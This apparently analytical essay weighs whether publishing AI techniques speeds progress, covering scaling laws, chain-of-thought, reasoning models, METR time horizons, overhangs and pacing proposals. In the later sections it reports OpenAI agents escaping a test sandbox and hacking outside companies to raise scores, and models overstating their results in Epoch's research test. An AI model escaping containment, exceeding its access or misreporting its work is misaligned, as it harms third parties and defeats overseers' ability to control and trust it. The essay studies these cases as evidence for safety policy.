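In January 2020, OpenAI published scaling laws for language models, which are formulas for how much better a model predicts text as its size, training data and training computing power increase. In May, OpenAI published a paper describing how it had built GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. Together, the papers suggested that developers could get much better AI mainly by spending more money.

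Few people drew that conclusion immediately. The writer Gwern Branwen recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the GPT-3 paper received "no fanfare and much scoffing", because such a large model seemed a huge waste for moderately better test scores.

In his summer 2020 essay *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Andy Jones worried that people had been able to build far more powerful AI for some time without realising it. He expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months. If a model 1,000 times larger still didn't rival humans, he thought progress would "hopefully slow down" to the pace at which hardware had improved in the 2010s. He was predicting a version of smoothing, with a burst of growth followed by a lull.

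The burst was much slower than Jones expected. Nine months later, he called his essay "shrill" and wrote that reality had fallen well short of his fears. He still believed in the overhang, but persuading people with large budgets to fund such projects had proved much harder than he had thought. Google's PaLM appeared almost two years after GPT-3 and used only about eight times as much computing power. At fivefold growth a year, a hundredfold increase over GPT-3 takes almost three years, until about the release of GPT-4. A thousandfold increase takes a little over four years, until the autumn of 2024, when AI progress sped up.

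Google had invented the Transformer and had plenty of chips, but it is unclear whether it would have scaled up without OpenAI's example. In the comments on *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Branwen argued that Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on speculative work, while DeepMind expected to build human-level AI by combining many separately invented parts. According to a later comment, both had moved "enormously towards scaling" since GPT-3, DeepMind fairly quickly.

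But the idea was not new. Researchers at Baidu had published similar scaling laws in December 2017, and Google had needed only about half a year to build a model eight times larger than GPT-2. Rivals lacked the conviction to bet on scaling until they saw GPT-3. This makes GPT-3 the best of the four cases for the critics' view that a disclosure can redirect a whole field. It also shows that publishing an insight may have little effect until somebody demonstrates it at great expense.

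The 2020 scaling laws also contained a mistake that went uncorrected until March 2022, when DeepMind reported that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. A model a quarter of the size, trained on more than four times as much text, performed better for about the same computing power. Any company with enough chips could have discovered this earlier. This valuable idea went unpublished for 26 months while some of the world's best-funded laboratories worked on the problem, although Christiano is right that people often find good ideas quickly.

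### Reasoning in writing

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Christiano, people at OpenAI discussed it before they trained GPT-3, and people outside OpenAI independently thought of it several times within two months of the model's release. Yet Jason Wei and colleagues at Google didn't publish the paper that made it famous until January 2022, about 20 months after GPT-3.

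Conjecture thought this delay had "drastically slowed down progress". It said that for years only a small group of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's models, knew the trick. Once it became public, labs began training models to reason this way.

Christiano replied that the delay had almost no effect. He thought the trick hadn't spread because it didn't yet work very well and few people had access to GPT-3. It became popular once models were good enough to benefit from it, and he thought any researcher who wanted AI to solve mathematics problems would have tried it.

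Wei and colleagues' results mostly support him. On a set of school mathematics problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised the score of a 137-billion-parameter Google model from 6.5% to 14.3%, and that of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. Smaller models gained little or nothing. If everyone had known the technique in 2020, no model they had then would have gained much from it.

Conjecture has a better case on training. In early 2023, Christiano asked what significant improvement had come from training models to reason in writing, since neither ChatGPT nor OpenAI's programming model Codex relied on it. The following year, OpenAI released o1, which did improve significantly through such training. More publicity in 2020 still might not have led to o1 much sooner. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior succeeds, so a model has to succeed sometimes before it can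 learn, and the models of 2020 seldom solved hard problems.

A study of rediscovery therefore has to record both when someone first had an idea and when it became useful. Chain-of-thought prompting was first rediscovered within two months, and the long wait afterwards was largely for better models.

### ChatGPT and ten billion dollars

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed how many people wanted such a product, but it revealed little about technique. OpenAI had already published its method of training models on human feedback, and Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude that spring.

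Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as adding about $10 billion of investment in AI, by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought that much too high. He argued that ChatGPT had such an impact because people had badly underestimated language models, and that they would soon have noticed their mistake anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He suggested asking how much investment the release had brought forward, and by how long.

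Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they used the same units. Habryka guessed that AI investment, broadly defined, totaled $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that such an increase was plausible. He calculated that one year of it would bring powerful AI less than a week closer, and estimated the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the added investment was three to five times as dangerous as ordinary AI investment because more of it went directly towards AGI, and he worried about the number of companies joining the race.

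OpenAI released GPT-4 about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have impressed investors just as much, ChatGPT brought the surge of investment forward by at most 15 weeks. Habryka's highest figure, 16 weeks, can then be right only if each week of earlier investment brought powerful AI more than a week closer, or if ChatGPT had some lasting effect that GPT-4 would not have had. Google's alarm might have been such an effect. But Christiano's reasoning also depends on GPT-4 coming out on the same date without ChatGPT.

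They also disagreed about whether another company would have trained an equally appealing chatbot. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of February 2023, which behaved so badly towards some users that he called it "economically unviable". He treated it as a natural experiment because he believed Microsoft had used the next-best training method. That belief rested on an outsider's guess, so the episode is only suggestive. Christiano expected ordinary training on good examples of dialogue to work nearly as well.

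New AI computing capacity grew fastest in 2023 and more slowly from 2024. One would expect this pattern if investors had spent money on chips sooner than they otherwise would have, but a shortage of chips would also produce it.

### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, rivals learned that reinforcement learning for reasoning was worth scaling up. DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model about ten weeks later. In January 2025 it released the finished version, DeepSeek-R1, with downloadable weights and a paper explaining the method.

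DeepSeek was probably already working along these lines when o1 appeared in September 2024, since it had published, seven months earlier, the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1. OpenAI's announcement may therefore have saved it only some months of doubt. But OpenAI had its first convincing results in mid-2023, by Pachocki's account, and no competitor announced a comparable model in the following 14 months or so.

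The kind of reinforcement learning used for DeepSeek's R1 model is the clearest candidate for an insight that arrived when there was unused computing power to exploit it. Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, had been the main cost of building a language model. DeepSeek's figures imply that the reinforcement learning for R1 took only about 5% as much computing as pretraining its base model. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI said it had used about as much computing on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pretraining.

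Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of computing and reinforcement learning takes 5. A company can increase reinforcement learning 20-fold, to 100 units, while less than doubling its total, from 105 to 200. The next tenfold increase would take the total from 200 to 1,100. Progress from scaling up reinforcement learning should therefore be fast at first and slow down once that training takes a large share of the computing budget. The chips were already in use, but companies could move them from other work.

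Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found clear acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. On those three, two straight trends, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. An overhang would produce such a jump. The faster trend looks more like lasting acceleration, although scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base could also produce it temporarily.

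The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It uses tasks on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works best, so progress may have sped up much less in other areas.

Companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought models might by then complete half of all software tasks that take a person eight hours. Instead, he saw progress on such tasks perhaps 50% faster than before, without any very large jumps. This is a mild effect for the best example of an overhang. Either the overhang was smaller than people feared, or developers found the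 technique early enough to use it up gradually.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that their instructions and measures of success are much clearer than those in most jobs.

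In METR's original data, which covered 2019 to early 2025 and so mostly predated 2024, time horizons doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used more tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The older tasks had given 165 and 109 days for the same periods, so the estimate depends considerably on the choice of tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Their tasks include new and harder ones, so the rise from 89 to 110 days isn't evidence of a slowdown.

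METR's data include only three models from before 2023, so they provide little evidence about GPT-3's effect. They provide more evidence about reasoning models. The last column of the next table is calculated from METR's estimates and the models' release dates.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 to 6 minutes | 18 months or more |
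| o3, the successor to o1 | April 2025 | 2 hours | About 2.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | About 5 months |

OpenAI's models hardly improved on these tasks in the year after GPT-4, then improved extremely fast. Progress at the frontier slowed again after o3. We would expect roughly this pattern if a missing technique had arrived after computing capacity had grown, and developers had then used up its easiest gains.

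But a doubling time of five months is still shorter than the earlier seven months, so growth did not fall below its earlier trend. The estimates are also very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.5 runs from under three hours to about twelve, so the last doubling time could be anywhere from under three months to more than a year. And some of the improvement between GPT-4o and o3 did not depend on reasoning models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't one, also did much better than GPT-4o.

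Early in 2026, a forecaster on LessWrong predicted that once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute, doubling times would return to seven months by 2027, leaving AI about two years ahead of its old trend. That outcome would have supported the smoothing account, but the slowdown hadn't appeared by November.

### Why the faster trend doesn't settle the matter

Spending on AI grew rapidly over the same period, and AI systems began doing much of the research. Either change could hide a slowdown. If progress had fallen back to one doubling every 7.2 months and AI assistance had made research twice as productive, METR would still have measured a doubling time of 3.6 months. METR did find that Anthropic's pace of progress had about doubled, mostly because of AI. But that speedup is relative to a period that already included the first reasoning models, so one can't simply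 divide it out of the time-horizon trend.

Public data may not show whether progress is still speeding up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's released models could see a single step up with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. He thinks the company's unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

Every major developer saw o1, so there is also no comparison group to show what would have happened if OpenAI had kept it secret. The closest substitute is to compare companies that used the technique at different times. A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started in 2024, makes this comparison with Epoch AI's capability index. On that index, the 2024 acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate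 of progress also roughly doubled. The commenter asks why this later change shouldn't be the same reinforcement learning speed-up, a year late.

If that is right, some of the acceleration METR attributes to AI assistance came from a technique OpenAI revealed in 2024. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise thinks that some of the recent speed-up came from progress being easier to make, as with reinforcement learning, and not from more research effort. This explanation would also mean that disclosure helped a well-funded rival surprisingly little. Anthropic could read DeepSeek's method in January 2025, yet its progress sped up only towards the end of the year. A company can't get much out of a published method until it has built the training tasks and computing systems needed to use it.

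Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 help to separate these explanations. They give the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that this loss fell slowly and steadily from 2022, then about seven times as fast from February 2026.

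The loss shows no break in 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning models arrived. That makes it less likely that a general surge in investment or research productivity caused that year's acceleration, since either should have improved pretraining too. Reinforcement learning alone cannot explain the break in 2026.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, suggests that an overhang inside OpenAI was the cause. By this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it applied all the improvements at once and used the computing power that had accumulated. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the first of the new models as two years of research coming together.

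gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, and AI assistance could explain some of the change. But it would be a good example of held-back progress returning in a jump. It would be a much weaker argument for publication, because OpenAI already had the ideas. What it lacked was a way to make very large training runs work.

### Can AI rediscover a method?

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI directly tested whether AI models could rediscover a human advance. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, one model had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

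This is some evidence against the idea that any useful technique is about to be discovered anyway. The models had a clear goal but still fell far short of the human result. But the test covers only one method, and an AI industry with thousands of researchers and billions of dollars has far more chances to find something than one model with a small budget.

Two newer models already had information about the method from their training. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They may have done better because they were more capable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the information. Still, the result fits with Anthropic's apparent delay in benefiting from reinforcement learning, since in both cases information about what worked was not enough.

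If AI gets better at this kind of research, it will rediscover methods faster. Keeping a method secret would then delay others less, so there would be less to lose by publishing it. For now, the results suggest that a lab whose competitors rely on current models can keep a good method to itself for a while, unless the competitors' human researchers find it or somebody steals it.

### How to measure rediscovery lags

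AI companies' records would give a better estimate. Investigators could choose about 30 techniques that have been public for at least two years, including minor ones, before looking at how quickly anyone rediscovered them. For each technique, they would use dated code and experiment logs to find out when each company first made it work. They would also need to know whether the company found it independently or learned of it from a paper, a product or a new employee.

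Averaging the lags between discovery and independent rediscovery would underestimate how long rediscovery takes. No one can independently rediscover a technique after it is published, so the average would include only rediscoveries fast enough to come before publication. Investigators could instead divide the total months rivals spent without the technique while it was secret by the number of independent rediscoveries.

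Suppose, with invented numbers, that these periods add up to 1,200 months across techniques and rivals, and that rivals made 40 independent discoveries. One rival then takes 30 months on average to find a technique. With four rivals looking, the first finds it after about 7.5 months on average, if they work independently and are equally likely to succeed in any month. Real companies would break both assumptions to some extent. They may also publish sooner when they think a competitor is close, which would make rediscovery look slower than it is.

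An experiment could measure how much each kind of disclosure helps. Investigators would give four groups of research teams the same unsolved problem. The first group would get no hints, the second would learn only that some approach works, the third would learn which approach it is, and the fourth would get the full method. Investigators could then compare how long each group takes to achieve half the gain the method is known to produce. The method would have to be unpublished, or the teams would have to be AI models trained before it appeared.

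METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows that a similar design is practical. METR randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and measured how much faster they could make the same training program run over eight hours. Those using the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The same experiment would test disclosure if it varied what participants knew instead of which model they used.

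The records would be the hardest part to get. Kaplan (2026) observes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share even their pretraining loss, although he published Anthropic's curve in December in response to OpenAI's. A list of dates for techniques everyone already uses would reveal much less to a competitor than a current loss curve.

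## Is time close to dangerous AI worth more, and is it used?

Christiano's case for accepting faster AI progress in the near term depends on his 2023 guess that a day close to dangerous AI is worth about two days in 2023. It also depends on people spending that later day on safety rather than racing. AI has since come much closer to being dangerous, so we can now compare his guess with what people have done in 2026.

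### What researchers can do now that they couldn't in 2023

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, thinks extra time is worth far more now than it was in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that slowing AI made little sense then because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks another year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

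If he is right, a year now is worth far more than two years were in 2023, and speeding AI up then could have been worthwhile even if little of the lost time was regained later. But he thinks the valuable period has already begun, so he wants to slow AI down.

He probably underestimates how useful 2023 was. METR was already testing GPT-4 as an agent that year, and it drew on that experience when it assessed Anthropic's research in 2026. An evaluator set up in the last few months before dangerous AI would not have time to gain such experience.

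Real systems also cause accidents, which get more attention than predictions do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their locked environment and hacked at least two outside companies to improve their scores, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that developers might have to pace AI so that society could adapt to new capabilities. Amodei says he wants a slowdown both because of the incident and because AI has been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer.

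AI can also do some of the safety work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) reports that AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures, so an agent could try a method, check the score and try again.

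Agents do much worse when nobody can score the answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would reach 60% about once in 25 attempts. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

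AI help therefore makes research time close to dangerous AI much more productive for problems that are already defined and measurable, but perhaps hardly more productive for choosing problems. We don't yet have a way to score attempts to find out whether a model much cleverer than its testers is deceiving them. The results also come from small models, and nobody knows how many of the fixes would work on large ones.

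### Work that has to happen in order

Some work takes a fixed amount of time however many people or agents join in. Suppose a safety method needs three eight-month trials, and researchers need the results of each to design the next, so the trials take two years in total. A thousand extra agents might improve each trial, but they couldn't run the trials in parallel. For this kind of work, a day close to dangerous AI is worth no more than an earlier one, so the world is worse off if publishing early removes more days than it adds later.

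Political institutions also work one step at a time, because people have to draft rules, argue about them and train inspectors. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

The quickest official response of 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Even so, the minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, 124 days later. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, they will grow 2.2-fold between the signing and the deadline. Political attention makes days close to dangerous AI more valuable because politicians finally act, but more of the remaining AI progress happens during each step they take.

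### Early or late in the takeoff

The most valuable time may also come before the most dangerous time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month takeoff from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Its main numbers, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, are judgment-based estimates from the AI Futures Project.

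Gan measures danger as a monthly hazard, which is roughly the chance of catastrophe in a given month, added up over time. The value of pausing for one more month is then

*mA* − *w*,

where *A* is the danger still ahead, *m* is roughly the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and *w* is the danger of keeping the current model running for that month. At the start of the takeoff, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.39 and *w* is only 0.002, so the month is worth 0.117.

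The same formula gives about 0.09 in month 12 and 0.04 in month 15. The value is negative after month 15.9. By then the models in use are very dangerous, and less future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce.

Gan also tests the idea that researchers learn more from stronger models. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, the best time for a year-long pause is still the beginning. If half of what researchers learn from early models stops working on later ones, the best time is month 2. If both are true, the best time is month 9, but waiting until then reduces the final risk only from 30% to 27%.

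Time is probably most valuable when models are strong enough to teach researchers something but too weak to do great harm, so a day isn't necessarily worth more the closer it is to dangerous AI. Early disclosure could still be a good trade if the time it gives back comes at the start of takeoff, but it could be worthless if that time comes in the last few weeks.

Gan's result depends heavily on *m*, and as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger.

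### What pacing amounts to so far

Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development without stopping it. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown and did not ask anyone to begin one.

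In September, Amodei went further and proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He committed Anthropic only to the evaluators because he thought the other steps needed cooperation.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed a legal speed limit for AI that improves AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model.

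Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects the legal wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, assuming the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Anthropic's 14-day wait would gain about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout takeoff.

The six-week training delay would gain much less. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the next training run starts with six weeks of additional improvements. If the estimate is right, Anthropic makes up about 94% of the delay. This small overhang shows why delaying one stage of development does little while the others continue.

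*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), also written for the AI Futures Project, proposes a larger restriction. From January 2027, companies would use no more than 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable, and outside auditors would check compliance. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company without limits uses 64% of its computing power for such research. For a cut from 64% to 15%, Gan's formulas give a delay of about nine months over the 18-month takeoff. That is reasonably close to Larsen and Dean's estimate, though Gan's scenario relies on the same group's numbers.

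| Step | Status on 5 December 2026 | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary commitment, due by 31 December | No direct delay |
| Six-week training delay at Anthropic | Voluntary, announced | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait at Anthropic | Voluntary experiment, announced | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated |
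| Wait of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies | Proposed law | About 2 months until AI research is fully automated |
| 15% cap on capability research | Proposal | About a year until an intelligence explosion |

The commitment in the first row comes from the White House Accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to it, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Auditors could make a later speed limit enforceable, but hiring an auditor doesn't slow a company down.

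So the measures that companies have adopted gain days or weeks, while those that would gain months or more are still proposals. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI starts improving itself, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

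Lifland and Amodei disagree about more than how long to wait. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious about an agreement. If China then insisted on racing, he would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing.

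### Who would use the time to race

A company that slows down alone also gives its rivals time to catch up. Amodei admits that being in the lead lets Anthropic set a better example but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the better example doesn't justify the acceleration, because in his view Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence while setting safety standards that are far too low.

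The same worry applies to countries. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the worry is smaller than people think because the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. An American company with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese rival could do research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI was equally good. It could match the rival's research speed with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for customers, safety and security. Parrack also thinks that pacing might slow companies little overall, since accidents, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

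Parrack accepts that the lead isn't safe if others can steal or copy what American companies know. In another model, from *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes that a country six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader halts, this knowledge gradually runs out, and the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. The faster knowledge spreads, through theft or publication, the less time a leader can pause without losing its lead.

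### Would pacing build an overhang?

For anyone worried about an overhang, it matters what happens to the chips while research slows. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) opposes a pause for a related reason. He thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and resume later in a worse position. He is more open to pacing, in which society chooses how fast AI develops and slows it when institutions can't cope, but he complains that nobody has worked out what this means in practice.

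Leicht's objection is a good one if only the number of chips changes during a pause, but it is weaker if security, safety methods or international agreements improve faster than chips accumulate.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists overhangs among the ways restraint could do harm, since a society that hasn't adapted might suddenly face years of accumulated progress. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, still favours building the ability to slow down, because safety work takes time even if AI does most of it. He also thinks opponents of restraint often avoid saying what they would do if humanity's survival depended on having more time. He worries less about overhangs than about restraint concentrating power or giving authoritarian governments an advantage.

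In Gan's first model, an overhang could let companies make up more than half of the delay from a pause. Suppose they pause for the first 12 months of the takeoff while their computing power keeps doubling every six months, then return to full speed. After the pause, the takeoff lasts about 11 months instead of 18, so it ends only about five months late.

In this model, the pause still reduces the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if researchers learn nothing from it, because companies later pass through the dangerous levels faster and so spend less time running dangerous models. But Gan assumes that the danger of moving from one level to the next doesn't depend on how quickly it happens. People who worry about overhangs believe a fast climb is much more dangerous. Whether an overhang is harmful depends on that assumption, and nobody has tested it.

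The plans for pacing deal with the chips in different ways. Suppose a company spends 64% of its computing power on capability research, and a restriction lasts two years. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, gives a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year for worldwide sales. If the company's stock of chips grows at the same rate, it will be 6.25 times as large when the restriction ends.

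| Restriction | Research computing just before it ends, compared with before it began | Immediate increase if the company returns to 64% |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, with chips still arriving | None | From nothing to 6.3 times the old level |
| 15% cap, with chips still arriving | 1.5 times | 4.3-fold, to 6.3 times the old level |
| Pause, with no new chips | None | From nothing to the old level |

The company has the same research computing after either of the first two restrictions, but under the cap it has kept building somewhat stronger systems and learning from them. The possible jump under the cap also stays at 4.3-fold however long the cap lasts, whereas the gap left by a pause grows every year.

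Lifting a restriction gradually would avoid the jump. After the two-year pause, the company could restart capability research at its old level with only about 10% of its computing power. Gan uses the same idea in a policy that has companies study safety first, then develop AI at the original pace with a smaller share of their chips. So the overhang is dangerous mainly if the restriction collapses or is lifted all at once.

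Under the 15% cap, most of the freed computing power goes to customers. They could probably use it, given the shortage that *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) also describes. A company would lose revenue if it later took the chips back, but that would be a weak deterrent if it thought it was about to build superintelligence, and OpenAI has already shown that it can move much of its computing power between models within a week. Serving more customers also brings in money for more chips, so this plan keeps the chips busy but probably increases their number.

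MIRI's researchers would restrict chips and research together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, somewhat less than DeepSeek needed for R1, and require approval for those above 10²². Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At half their top speed, 16 of these chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ calculations.

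Limiting computing power alone wouldn't be enough. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that such limits are unlikely to slow the discovery of better algorithms dramatically, unless they are very low. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the largest legal training run after two years would achieve as much as one with nine times the computing power today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban much of the research on algorithms. Carlsmith thinks this would be considerably harder to enforce than limits on chips, because inspectors can't easily see research.

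Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would stop an insight overhang from growing if its research ban worked. But it would let people use new chips for existing AI as long as the chips were tracked, so the stock of monitored chips could keep growing. They plan to keep the restrictions until alignment is solved, which could take decades, and the chips would matter most if the treaty failed before then.

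In Gan's second model, the growing stock of chips could itself cause a treaty to fail. If two rival countries pause while chips accumulate, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. Deterring cheating then requires stricter monitoring, which eventually costs more than a country gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to under six after two years, and cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts 31.8 months.

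Plan A, an international plan published by the AI Futures Project in 2026, includes a five-year pause starting in 2035. By Gan's illustrative numbers, this pause would be too long even with the cheaper monitoring, unless countries also slowed the growth of chips, responded faster to cheating or made the agreement more valuable in other ways. The worry about overhangs is therefore also a reason to include chips in a slowdown, and it counts against pacing only if nobody can control the chips or agree on how to resume.

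### What would show that the time is being used

The clearest sign that the time is being used would be more computing power for safety research, not just less for capability research. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its computing power to 19%. Of the 45 percentage points this frees, 32 go to customers and only about seven to research that doesn't make AI more capable. The AI Futures Project's earlier plan would reserve much more. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest minimum shares of 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for everything else.

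In Gan's first model, what companies do during a pause matters more than a modest change in its start date. If they give all their chips to customers, a month's pause at the start of the takeoff is worth about 0.06. If they move the capability researchers' chips to safety, it is worth 0.255, more than four times as much. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that held capability research to 7.7% of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world would spend longer with each dangerous model.

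Outsiders can't check any of this without good records of how companies use their chips. The fuller version of the 15% plan, by Dean and Larsen (2026), would have companies log and classify every job on their chips and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total computing power, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the limit.

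Lifland and colleagues propose a simple way to stop companies from passing off capability research as safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the computing power they counted as safety research. Rivals could then use any capability insights they found, so a company would have little reason to mislabel its capability research. Publication here would be meant to prove that a company was using the time as promised.

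A waiting period needs a different test. Before its first 14 days begin, Anthropic could announce which questions it hopes to answer about the new model and which results would make it wait longer. If it always stops after 14 days regardless of what it finds, the wait is only a delay. Evaluators could also take fixes that AI agents found on small models and try them on the next frontier model. If most of them still worked, that would be direct evidence that safety research done now protects against later systems, and the first real measurement of Gan's *m*.
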